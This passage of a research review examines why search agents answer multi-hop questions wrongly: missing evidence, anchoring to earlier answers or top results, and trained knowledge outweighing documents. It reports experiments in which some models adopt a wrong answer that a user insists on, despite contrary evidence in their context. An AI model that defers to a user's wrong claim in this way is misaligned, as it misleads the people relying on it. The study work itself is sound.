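A model that compacts a history has to choose what to keep before it receives later questions. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026) gives an example using a short text about Pushkin. A method that kept the sentences needed to say whether Pushkin was a published author deleted the ones about what happened to him in 1820, so a reader of the shortened text could no longer answer a question about those events. Similarly, an agent that compacts its notes while researching where Edith Vale came from has little reason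 to keep a line about Thomas Reeve. This is a problem for agents that hold a wrong conclusion, because the evidence against it often looks irrelevant if the conclusion is assumed to be true.

### Giving the agent the passage directly

The most direct test of this explanation is to skip the first three stages. Pagadala and colleagues placed a decisive passage in the agent's instructions at the start of the run and then let it search freely. For comparison, other runs received a neutral passage that did not settle the question. The decisive passage raised accuracy by 51.0 percentage points for Qwen3.5 (interval 35 to 66) and by 22.4 points for Nemotron (interval 8 to 40).

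Qwen3.5's results are close to what the first explanation predicts. It had failed on most of these questions by itself, but when given the decisive passage, it answered correctly in 23 of 25 runs. Planting a wrong answer earlier in the conversation made hardly any difference, since it still answered correctly in 21 of 25. It also searched about half as often with the passage as without it.

The gain is probably larger than perfect retrieval would produce, because the researchers supplied short excerpts that a model had already checked for relevance. An agent that finds the right page itself still has to pick out the few lines that matter from everything else it has collected.

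Nemotron failed in a different way. Although the passage was in its context from the start, it answered correctly in only 12 of 26 runs without the planted answer and 9 of 26 with it. In 19 of the 51 runs that finished without a technical error, it searched until the 20-round limit and then returned nothing, even when the program removed the tools and prompted it for a final answer. It was right in 21 of the 26 runs where it gave an answer the scorer could read.

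Nemotron could understand these passages, since it answered the same questions correctly 89% of the time when given the passages without search tools. With search tools, it returned no answer at all, so it wasn't repeating the planted one. It failed at the last stage. The user still sees an error that the agent didn't correct, but neither better retrieval nor a model that revises its conclusions more readily would fix it.

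The settings may explain some of these failures. For these runs, the researchers switched off extended reasoning and limited most replies to 4,096 tokens. The scorer also rejected answer lines in bold type, though accepting them would have added only four correct runs to Nemotron's total. In the earlier set of 100 questions, where Nemotron could reason at length, it repeated the planted answer 21 times. In the unaided runs of this second experiment, it never repeated the planted answer, but 68% of its runs with a planted answer ended without a readable answer. The set-up can therefore affect whether a model appears easily misled or unable to finish.

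### Wrong answers with the evidence in the context

To test the fourth stage by itself, Pagadala and colleagues removed the search tools and supplied the passages. They added two more open-weight models, Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-120b. Each model received up to 3,000 words from the benchmark's evidence documents, including a passage with the correct answer. In some conversations, an earlier assistant turn said "The answer is" followed by the planted answer. In others, the user claimed to be certain of the planted answer and asked the model to confirm it.

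If delivery were the whole problem, the planted answer should have made no difference here, because the model had the same passages with and without it. The table gives the rate of adoption and then the paired change in accuracy when the passages contain the correct answer:

| Model | Adoption after confident assistant, neutral passages | Adoption after confident assistant, passages with the answer | Accuracy change, confident assistant | Accuracy change, insisting user |
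|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 37.9% | 2.1% | 0.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Gemma | 50.0% | 0.6% | −1.1 points | −2.4 points |
| gpt-oss | 63.0% | 3.0% | −2.0 points | −12.6 points |
| Nemotron | 88.9% | 27.5% | −16.1 points | −32.9 points |

The explanation fits the results for three of the four models when the assistant is confident. These models often repeated the planted answer when the passages lacked the correct one, but almost never when the passages included it. Their accuracy fell by 2 points or less.

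Nemotron is the exception. When the conversation contained the planted answer, it lost 102 correct answers and gained 18 over 523 questions. In 82 of those losses it gave the planted answer, even though the passages contained the correct one. Missing evidence can't explain the losses, since Nemotron had answered the same questions correctly from the same passages when the planted answer was absent.

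Someone who favours the first explanation could reply that Nemotron never fully took in the passages. The passages contain the correct answer somewhere, but the researchers did not check that they prove it. Without any planted answer, Nemotron was right only 73% of the time, compared with 95% for gpt-oss. If the evidence was unclear to Nemotron, it had more reason to rely on an earlier answer. But how confidently the assistant stated that answer also made a large difference. Nemotron repeated the planted answer in 7.5% of responses when the assistant offered it as an unsure guess and in 27.5% when the assistant stated it flatly, although the passages were the same and the confident version added no evidence.

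Accuracy fell more when the user insisted on the planted answer. Nemotron lost 32.9 points, mostly by agreeing with the user. Gpt-oss lost 12.6 points, mainly by declining to answer. Of the 67 correct answers it lost, 34 became abstentions, 19 the planted answer, 12 some other wrong answer, and two replies without a single answer. Some of the abstentions may only be refusals to confirm the user's claim.

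Clear, short evidence nearly eliminated the problem when the planted answer was only a guess. In a smaller study, an earlier turn tentatively offered a wrong answer, and five models then received brief excerpts that a model had checked to confirm they settled the question. The models repeated the wrong answer in one of 156 responses. In that case, the question asked who wrote a university article and described at length a researcher the article quotes. The excerpts named the author and included a biography of the researcher that omitted the researcher's name. Qwen3.5 decided that the biography described the person in the planted answer, though it noticed that the institutions did not match. It then concluded that the question must have asked for the wrong person, and gave the planted name.

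### How failures divide in other studies

Other researchers have sorted the failures of multi-hop systems by whether the evidence was available, and their results depend heavily on the questions. Wang and colleagues found that their agents never surfaced a gold page on 43% to 47% of BrowseComp-Plus questions. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the agents surfaced at least one gold page for about 95% of questions in most set-ups, but on 48% to 60% of questions they opened one and still answered wrongly.

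That second figure overstates how often agents fail after finding the evidence they need. Wang and colleagues counted a wrong answer as this kind of failure if the agent had opened any gold page, but a multi-hop question needs facts from several. An agent that read about the bridge but never found a page about its designer would be in the same group as one that read both and drew the wrong conclusion. They also required answers to match the key exactly, so a correct answer in different words could count as a failure.

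Nahid and Rafiei (2025), in *PRISM*, use a stricter test, counting the evidence as retrieved only if the system had every passage that the benchmark marks as necessary. Among its wrong answers, the share that it gave with the complete evidence was:

| Benchmark | Wrong answers given with complete evidence |
|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 54% |
| HotpotQA | 37% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 33% |
| MultiHopRAG | 13% |

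(The caption of the paper's own table describes these as shares of the questions with complete evidence, but the paper's error counts fit only the reading given here. The MuSiQue figure, for instance, is exactly 97 out of 181 wrong answers.)

On the first three benchmarks, then, between about a third and just over half of the errors occurred even though retrieval had found the needed evidence. The model was GPT-4o, which is now old. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, it only had to choose from 10 or 20 candidate passages, which is much easier than retrieval on the web. If retrieval were harder, missing evidence would account for a larger share of the errors.

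Nahid and Rafiei also found that models use evidence less well when irrelevant text surrounds it. On HotpotQA, the model's answer matched the key 44% of the time when it was given all the candidate passages for a question, and 65% of the time when it was given only the supporting facts. On MuSiQue the figures were 20% and 39%. The necessary facts were present in both conditions, so the difference comes from the irrelevant text. An agent that has searched for 20 rounds has a lot of such text in its context, and a supporter of the first explanation can fairly say that evidence surrounded by it only partly reaches the model.

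The model matters as much as the questions. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) sorted 3,273 errors by agents that answered questions about a collection of 800 PDF documents:

| What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The agent had the wrong document | 35.7% |
| It had the right document but the wrong page | 23.0% |
| It had the right page but gave a wrong answer | 28.8% |
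| It refused to answer | 12.6% |

Wrong documents and wrong pages make up nearly 59% of the errors, which supports the first explanation. But only 17% of the benchmark's questions are multi-hop, and the 59% is an average across models that differ widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the wrong document in 21% of all its answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from 2025, had the wrong document in only 4% of its answers and misread the right page in 9%. Stronger agents generally made a larger share of their mistakes after finding the right page.

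The paper nevertheless calls retrieval the main bottleneck. Its evidence is that people who received the right pages scored 99%, while people who had to use the search tool scored 82%, the same as the best agent. This shows that people can answer nearly all the questions from the right pages. But no agent was tested with those pages supplied, so the comparison doesn't show how many errors agents would still make.

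Kimi K2.6, one of the six agents in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, fits the pattern of stronger agents failing later. It was the only agent that had retrieved a gold document in more than half of its failures, and the share was about three quarters among failures in which it gave an answer. Not all of these are failures to use evidence, because the study counts a document as retrieved once it appears in the search results, whether or not the agent opens it. About a fifth of Kimi K2.6's wrong answers looked nearly identical to the answer key and may have been wrong only in format.

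For *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people read the runs instead of relying on page labels. Four annotators, with help from a language model, reviewed 1,243 failed runs by eight open-weight models and marked the earliest decision that made each run fail. Gaps in search coverage were one of six possible causes. The most common cause, at 27% of failures, was poor handling of candidate answers, and 46% of the decisive errors came in the last third of the run. The sample may understate retrieval failures because Liang and colleagues kept only runs in which an annotator could identify the mistake from the record, and a page that was never retrieved often doesn't appear in the record.

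## Second explanation: the agent is anchored to early answers and early search results

When the decisive passage is in the context and the model still repeats its old answer, better retrieval would not have helped. According to the second explanation, the agent gives too much weight to whatever came first, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. This may be an answer it has already written, the top search result, or the path its first few queries took. If this is right, an agent given the same evidence should revise more often when that evidence arrives in a different order or when its earlier answer is hidden.

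Bayes' rule gives a clear standard here, because the order of the evidence makes no difference to it. Suppose an agent reads one source for answer A and an independent one for answer B, each right 70% of the time. Each source multiplies the odds of A against B by a factor of its own:

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The two factors cancel regardless of which source the agent reads first. If swapping only the order of the sources changes the agent's answer, the agent must be giving weight to position. That can be reasonable on the real web, where search engines try to put the best pages at the top. But an agent's own earlier answer should carry no extra weight if it came from knowledge the model still has, because rereading it adds no evidence.

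### Showing a model its own earlier answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked a model a question and recorded its answer and confidence. They then asked again, with the first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". The model had no record of its first answer outside its context, so replacing the answer hid it completely. This experiment couldn't be run on people, because they would remember what they had said.

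The model had to choose which of two latitudes was correct for a city, for instance whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. In the second round, the prompt also described an adviser, another language model whose answer agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was blanked out. The prompt stated the adviser's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could choose both its answer and its accuracy. Gemma 3 12B, their main model, answered 2,000 questions under each of the 36 combinations.

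The model changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when the answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. These figures average over trials with disagreeing advice, agreeing advice and no advice, and only disagreement gives the model a reason to change. After disagreeing advice, the model changed a visible answer 39.2% of the time and a hidden one 85.0% of the time. It never changed a visible answer after agreeing advice or no advice.

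The lower rate is not necessarily the worse one, since 85% might be too high. To check, Kumaran and colleagues worked out how confident the model should have been in its first answer, given its initial confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy. The table shows how far its actual confidence was above or below that level, in percentage points:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
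|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +21 |
| Agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Disagrees | −30 | +9 |

The row without advice isolates the effect of seeing the answer, because the model received no new information. It still became 21 points too confident. The bottom row shows a bias in the other direction. When the model's answer was hidden, disagreeing advice lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while agreeing advice raised it by about the right amount (1.1 times).

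By Bayes' rule, advice that is right 70% of the time should overturn only answers held with less than 70% confidence, but when its first answer was hidden, Gemma usually gave up answers it held with up to 96% confidence. Advice with a stated accuracy of 50% gives no information when there are two options, yet it still overturned most answers held with less than 77% confidence.

The two biases can nearly cancel out. An agent that is 80% sure of Aldmoor and reads a 70% reliable source for Kelsmere should end up 63% sure of Aldmoor. If its confidence dropped 2.58 times as much as it should, it would end up about 37% sure and switch to Kelsmere. When the answer was visible, Gemma overreacted about twofold, but seeing the answer also raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points. On those averages, the agent would end up about 67% sure, close to the correct 63%.

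So a model can favour its own answer without being especially resistant to contradiction. When advice disagreed with its visible answer, the larger Gemma 3 27B was only 1 point too confident. GPT-4o was 25 points less confident than it should have been, and changed its visible answer 84% of the time. OpenAI's o1-preview behaved more like Gemma 3 12B, changing 36% of visible answers and 82% of hidden ones after disagreement, but the researchers could not measure its confidence.

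Two further tests rule out simple explanations. The first shows that the model doesn't just copy any visible answer. When the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and showed the model an obviously wrong "first answer", it changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real first answers. The second shows that the model doesn't keep visible answers only because text in the context outweighs what it recalls from training. The researchers invented cities and put all their latitudes in the context, so the model had nothing to recall. It still changed visible answers about half as often as hidden ones, 17.2% against 33.2%.

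Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models. The contradiction was also only an answer letter from an adviser whose accuracy was stated, whereas a retrieved document can explain why the earlier answer was wrong. Pagadala and colleagues tested the effect with real passages and found that a confidently stated earlier answer hurt Nemotron much more than it hurt the other three models.

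Related work suggests that the bias extends beyond this task. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* tested 19 models on tasks adapted from studies of people and found that they may judge options in ways that favour their own earlier choices. Asking a model how sure it is may not reveal the problem. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) argues that a model's stated confidence mainly reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer, and that the probabilities it assigns to its possible answers are a better guide to whether it is right.

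### First answers that survive further reasoning

Models also tend to come back to their first answers after thinking at length. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, asked two Qwen models for an immediate answer to each question and then had them work through the same question step by step. The table shows how often an answer that was wrong at first was still the same wrong answer after the reasoning:

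| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 26% | 32% |
| DetectBench (finding implicit clues) | 36% | 35% |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 62% | 59% |

These figures do not show that the first answer caused the second. A model that lacks a fact or misreads a story can make the same mistake twice without being influenced by its earlier answer. Shen and Yao's other results make this likely. They sampled 20 answers to each question, and where the most common answer was wrong, the wrong samples tended to cluster on one answer. For many of these questions, all the wrong samples agreed. The questions were also multiple-choice, which limits how many different mistakes a model can make.

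Qwen3-8B in fact preferred its later answers to its earlier ones. Shen and Yao took one answer from partway through the model's reasoning and another from the end, and asked it to choose between them when they differed. It picked the final answer 95% of the time on MMLU-Pro and 98% on MuSR. When only the earlier answer was correct, the model picked it in 7% of cases on MMLU-Pro and never on MuSR.

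The likely reason is that the later answer comes with more reasoning. Three other models also chose the final answer more than 90% of the time when they compared the full reasoning behind each answer, but only 62% to 70% of the time when they compared summaries of similar length. An agent may favour whichever conclusion it has written most about. In a long search, that could easily be the first one, because the agent has had more time to build on it. The experiment did not test this, because none of these models was searching.

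### The top search result

Xiao and Yu tested anchoring in agents that do search, using their fictional document worlds. They ran ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from 2026, through three experiments. In each, they kept the question and documents the same and changed what the agent saw first.

In the Stellenbrook Symposium world, the agent has to find out who directed the event in 2003. The correct answer is Ines Ashdown. The agent's first search returns three documents: a bulletin that names Maren Morrow, a set of recollections that names Ashdown, and an irrelevant page about Maren Marek. The bulletin comes before the recollections in one version and after them in the other. The agent has two tool calls left, so it can open both the bulletin and the recollections, open one and answer, or search again.

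An agent that opens only the top document will answer Morrow in one version and Ashdown in the other. One that opens both has found a source for each name, as in the run by Claude Haiku 4.5 that ended undecided. Xiao and Yu counted how much more often each model gave the wrong name when the wrong document came first:

| Model | Increase in wrong-name answers, in points | Runs in which the agent made no choice | Wrong name given after opening the correct document |
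|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 21% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 8% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 53% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 41% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 64% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 67% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 14% | 34% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 89% | 4% |

(The last column covers only runs with the wrong document first. The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, returned so many empty responses that its effect could lie in either direction.)

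Result order therefore affected all nine models, but in different ways. MiniMax M2.5 almost always opened the correct document but still tended to give whichever name came first. It gave the wrong name in about 69% of runs when the wrong document was first and about 3% when it was second. Opus 5 never gave the wrong name after opening the correct document, but it opened that document in only 58 of 200 runs when the wrong one was first. For Opus 5, anchoring and the first explanation describe the same failure, because the top result influenced which page it opened and it often stopped reading before it reached the correct document.

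GLM-5's small effect is less impressive than it looks, because the model declined to choose in 89% of runs and so had few chances to name the wrong person.

Xiao and Yu also gave the models the full text of all five relevant documents in one prompt, without search tools. The order effect then almost disappeared. They detected it only in Qwen3-Next, at 7.5 points, and ruled out an effect of more than 5 points in either direction for the other nine models.

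The evidence also differed in this comparison, so the result may not mean that searching makes agents more prone to anchoring. The full set favoured Ashdown by three documents to two, but an agent that searched once and opened both relevant results had evenly split evidence. If it had to name someone then, the top result was as good a choice as the other. An agent that broke ties by choosing the top result would show a large order effect without ever ignoring better evidence. Its mistake would be not looking for a third source, although the limit of three tool calls made that difficult.

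The size of the effect also depends on the rules of the test. In two earlier versions, with looser limits on tool calls and different ways of arranging the first page, the effect for Opus 5 was 7 and 36 points, compared with 26 in the main version. The effect was positive for every model in every version, so its direction is much better established than its size.

### Searches that start down a dead end

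An agent can also become attached to a line of search. People show the sunk-cost effect when they continue with something because of the effort they have already put into it. Xiao and Yu tested agents for this effect by giving them a record of earlier work that had led nowhere.

One question is which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Reaching the answer takes four steps. The curator came from the Halcyon Observatory delegation, Dagny Hollman led the delegation, Hollman left to found an organisation in Harrowgate, and that organisation was Cobalt Laboratories. Another trail leads from the event's organising committee to Ilsa Kalvane and a company called Meridian Analytics, but it never connects to the answer.

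The agent started with ten searches along the false trail already in its context, formatted as its own tool calls and results. It could then make 12 calls itself. Comparison runs started with ten searches for irrelevant documents, in a history of nearly the same length. Xiao and Yu counted a run as switching strategy if at least one new search returned mostly documents from the route to the answer.

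Qwen3-Next switched in every run when it had no history, in 87% of runs after the irrelevant history, and in 23.5% after the dead-end history. Of this 76.5-point drop, the long context accounts for 13 points and the content of the dead end for the other 63.5. Two dead-end searches were enough to cause a large drop.

The other models were much less affected. MiniMax M2.5 always switched. For the remaining seven, the dead-end history reduced switching by between 3.6 and 17.4 points compared with the irrelevant one, so they still changed direction in more than 80% of runs. (Fable 5 did not take part, because its safety filters block invented tool histories.)

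The wording of the prompt may explain part of the effect. After the history, the prompt told the agent to continue "from where you left off". An agent with a trail in its context could take this as an instruction to keep following it, while an agent with ten unrelated searches had no trail to follow. Qwen3-Next's result may therefore reflect an unusually strong tendency to follow instructions rather than to persist with earlier work.

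A separate test, in which the agents ran the searches themselves, supports the same conclusion. Xiao and Yu manipulated the first five searches to favour the false trail and left the later ones unchanged. Qwen3-Next made a sixth search in only 25 of 200 runs, and it left the false trail in 24 of those. In the other 175, it stopped before seeing any unmanipulated results. Stopping early was therefore a bigger problem for Qwen3-Next than staying on the false trail after further searching. However, the 25 runs that continued may not be typical, since an agent that keeps searching may already be uncertain about what it has found.

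Other studies also find that early steps matter, but they provide less evidence about whether agents resist correction. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) reports that errors in early exploration are the main cause of failure on BrowseComp, while on two other agent benchmarks, FRAMES and GAIA, more of the failures come later, when the agent uses tools or combines its findings. On BrowseComp, a bad first direction could easily keep the right page out of the search results, so these failures may fit the first explanation instead.

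*DeepRewind* (2026), which presents a system for rolling back early commitments, tested a GPT-4o research agent with good and bad starting beliefs. When the agent started from the least plausible of five competing beliefs, 46.4% of the commitments it accepted turned out to be invalid. A bad starting belief leads to more bad conclusions, but the figure does not measure how many of those conclusions the agent would have kept after seeing the evidence against them.

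Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of early commitment inside the model. They ran an agent based on Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions. At each step they recorded the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it uses to represent the text so far. When the ten runs on a question had more similar hidden states at the fourth step, they tended to vary less in length (a correlation of −0.35). This might mean that the agent had settled on an approach by then.

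A simpler explanation is that the runs had retrieved the same documents. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted the variation in length much better, with a correlation of −0.63, and once Mehta and Datta controlled for it, the hidden states added almost nothing to the prediction. On the hard questions, which needed at least two retrieval steps, the original correlation was near zero (−0.02). The hidden states were also about as similar when the agent was consistently wrong as when it was consistently right, so settling early did not in itself indicate an error.

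Mehta and Datta also told the agent at the third step to commit to a reasoning strategy. Its runs varied 28% less than with a neutral instruction of the same length, but accuracy did not change detectably. They acknowledge that they never observed an agent rejecting a correction. They found that runs become alike early on, which is compatible with anchoring but could also happen because the ten runs read the same pages.

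### Whether it matters whose answer it is

Kumaran and colleagues seem to disagree with Xiao and Yu about whether a model is anchored more strongly to its own work than to someone else's.

Kumaran and colleagues repeated their experiment but told Gemma 3 12B that the visible answer came from another language model of similar size, and the bias disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference well within what chance could produce. They concluded that the bias was specific to the model's own answers and came from something like a drive for self-consistency.

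Xiao and Yu gave agents a written summary of dead-end searches, introduced either as the agent's own earlier work or as notes from a previous assistant. They detected no difference in switching between the two versions for any of the ten models. The largest gap was for Qwen3-Next, which switched 8 points less often when the summary was introduced as the previous assistant's notes, the opposite of what self-consistency would predict.

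The two results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. The researchers showed Gemma an answer and measured whether it kept that answer. Xiao and Yu showed their agents a list of searches and documents, but no conclusion, and measured where the agents searched next. An agent could readily abandon a search path, whether its own or another's, and still tend to keep an answer it had given.

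Xiao and Yu's test also had little room to find a difference, because eight of the nine models switched in more than 80% of runs anyway in the main dead-end experiment. In Kumaran and colleagues' test, the new prompt attributed the answer to another model, but also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown. Gemma may have given the answer less weight because of that remark, rather than because the answer was not its own.

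Evidence from other models suggests that models are more confident in an answer when it is their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that six open-weight models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers supplied by a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced this overconfidence. In Pagadala and colleagues' search runs, however, identically worded wrong answers were equally harmful on average whether they came from the user or the assistant, so greater confidence in an answer does not always lead a model to repeat it after a search.

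A drive for self-consistency may also be too simple a description of what happens inside the model. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, inserted a one-word answer into a model's own turn and measured its effect on the model's answer to a different question. For example, the model might appear to have answered yes or no to "Is chess a sport?" before being asked whether chess is physically demanding. Changing that word shifted the probability of a yes to the next question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 open-weight models tested, and by 71 points in the other, which was very small.

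If the shift came only from models keeping their answers consistent, its direction should depend on what the two questions mean. Saying that chess is a sport might reasonably make a model more likely to say that it is physically demanding, and less likely to say that it is mainly a hobby. But in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the direction depended heavily on the role the prompt assigned. With the same questions, a first yes made a second yes more likely in only 12% of question pairs when the prompt cast the model as a survey respondent, but in 81% when it cast the model as a helpful assistant.

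Armstrong's models had no documents to read, and the questions were partly matters of opinion, so the experiment differs from the case of a search agent with a contradicted answer. It still shows that an early answer can influence later answers to different questions. In a multi-hop run, a wrong answer about who designed a bridge might affect the agent's later answers as well as its next query. The experiment also gives a reason to expect the strength and even the direction of the effect to vary between agent designs that use the same model.

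### A wrong guess from the user

In Xiao and Yu's third experiment, the early answer comes from the user. The agent has to say who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. The user suggests Maren Corvane but says they are unsure and asks the agent to check. The correct author is Dagny Vantiel, who is supported by three firsthand records from the time, while three later records support Corvane. The agent has eight tool calls, enough to read several records on each side.

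The table compares runs with the wrong guess to runs with no guess. Counter-evidence means a document that supports the correct author:

| Model | Accuracy lost, in points | Retrieved counter-evidence: no guess → wrong guess | Opened counter-evidence: no guess → wrong guess | Repeated the guess after opening counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76% → 21% | 76% → 21% | 12% |
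| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 76% → 35% | 76% → 33% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 76% → 66% | 58% → 26% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 76% → 75% | 75% → 68% | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 76% → 75% | 76% → 74% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75% → 75% | 75% → 74% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | 76% → 76% | 74% → 75% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | none detected | 80% → 81% | 77% → 78% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | none detected | 77% → 79% | 77% → 77% | 0% |

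(Xiao and Yu left Fable 5 out of this comparison too, again because of missing responses.)

The two GPT models mostly stopped finding the counter-evidence. After reading the guess, Luna put Corvane's name, or the equivalent name in other worlds, into 79% of its queries, compared with 14% without a guess. The search engine matched keywords, so these queries returned documents about the wrong candidate. Luna may have been trying to confirm the guess, or it may just have chosen unhelpful words while checking what the user asked it to check. A search engine that matches meaning instead of words might have returned evidence both for and against the guess.

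Qwen3-Next still found the counter-evidence in most runs but often did not open it. MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 usually opened it but sometimes repeated the guess anyway. Repeating the guess after opening the counter-evidence comes closest to a strict failure to revise, although MiniMax also gave the wrong name in 23% of runs where it opened the counter-evidence and nobody had suggested that name.

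Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 lost no detectable accuracy when the user guessed wrong, but all three had been sensitive to the order of search results in the Stellenbrook test. An agent can therefore resist a user's wrong guess and still rely too much on its top search result, so the experiments do not measure a single trait.

An agent may also follow the user's guess out of trust rather than anchoring. A correct guess raised accuracy by 2.0 to 30.5 points, so an agent whose users are usually right would benefit from listening to them. Xiao and Yu also had agents state their own hypothesis before searching. The effects were small and mixed, and the only one they detected was a 9.5-point improvement for GLM-5. But a model knows nothing about a fictional book, so its own hypothesis gave it little to become attached to.

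Xiao and Yu then tried two extra instructions on six of the models, with the wrong guess still in place. One told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. The other told it to open at least one source for each candidate it had seen. The change in accuracy, in percentage points, was:

| Model | Search for evidence against the hypothesis | Open a source for each candidate |
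|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |

Searching for contrary evidence nearly eliminated the 42-point loss that the wrong guess had caused for Sol. This makes sense because Sol had rarely repeated the guess when it found evidence against it. Telling agents to read a source for each candidate answer helped less, probably because an agent that has found only Corvane has no other candidate to read about.

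GLM-5 gained 30 points from the first instruction while opening counter-evidence only 1.5 points more often. It was already reading the right documents, so the instruction must have changed how it used them. MiniMax opened counter-evidence 7 points more often but became less accurate. Getting an agent to open more documents does not solve the problem if it gives too little weight to those it has already opened.

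## Third explanation: what the model learned in training outweighs the documents

An agent may read the decisive passage, with no earlier answer in its context to anchor it, and still reply with what it learned in training. According to the third explanation, the model in effect weighs each document against what it learned in training, and well-learned facts outweigh the document. In the Tarrowby Bridge run, the agent would answer Aldmoor because its training data had often linked Edith Vale with the bridge, while the county history is a single document. If this is right, agents should be least likely to correct their answers on well-known subjects, and hiding their earlier answers should not help much.

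Models can answer many questions from what they learned in training. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) tested two models without retrieval on 3,869 questions used to evaluate search agents. Qwen3-32B got 19% exactly right, and a DeepSeek model got 37%. An agent that ignored what it learned in training would therefore discard many correct answers.

### Two early findings that seemed to conflict

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) swapped names in passages so that the passages contradicted what a model had learned in training. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of on Germany. When asked whom the US fought in World War I, the model still answered Germany. Most of the models were versions of the language model T5, which the researchers had trained further to answer questions from a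 passage. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage.

They summarised the results with a *memorisation ratio*, which later studies adopted:

$$M = \frac{\text{original answers}}{\text{original answers} + \text{substituted answers}}$$

A T5 model trained on real search queries kept the original answer in up to 20% of cases, while one trained on questions about news articles kept it in up to 75%. This share also rose with model size, from under 15% to at least 50% on familiar questions.

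Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found nearly the opposite. They collected the answers a model gave without any documents, then had ChatGPT write fluent passages supporting different answers. When the prompt contained only these passages, ChatGPT kept its own answer 3.7% of the time on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying fame, and followed the passages the rest of the time. GPT-4 kept its answer 8.9% of the time and PaLM 2 15.8%.

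According to Jeripity Venkata's *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), models kept the trained answer in about 47% of cases in the first study and followed the document in about 96% of cases in the second. The 47% is at best a rough summary, given the range that Longpre and colleagues report.

Document quality probably explains much of the gap. The models Xie and colleagues tested often resisted the name-swapped passages but accepted the fluent ones. One swapped passage said that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument. A reader who notices an error in a document should trust it less, so resisting it is consistent with Bayes' rule. The fluent passages also contained more apparent evidence, such as a claim that an official website lists Néma as the capital of France, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fluency.

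Many of the fluent passages were also true, because when a model's closed-book answer was wrong, Xie and colleagues wrote the passage to support the correct one. ChatGPT's closed-book answers on PopQA were wrong about as often as they were right, so a good part of the 96% may have been cases where it replaced a wrong answer with the correct one.

In a later replication, *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) also found that fluent documents have more influence on a model's answers. When they replaced a single false sentence with a fluent passage making the same claim, the probability of the document's answer rose in all 31 models they tested, by a median of 19 percentage points. But in one small model, Pythia-2.8B, keeping the false sentence and adding a paragraph about plant cells after it had an even larger effect, raising the share of answers that followed the false sentence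 from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same irrelevant text often had the reverse effect.

### Stating an answer before seeing the document

Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies disagreed partly because they had put models in different situations. To test this, the study asked five models 450 PopQA questions closed-book, then asked again with a false sentence such as "The director of *Interstellar* is" followed by the wrong name. There were three versions:

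- The model saw only the false sentence and the question.
- The prompt first told the model what it had answered.
- The model's answer appeared as its own earlier turn in the conversation. The user then wrote "New source disagrees" and gave the false sentence and the question.

The table shows how often each model followed the false sentence:

| Model | Sentence alone | Told what it had answered | Own answer in an earlier turn |
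|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% |
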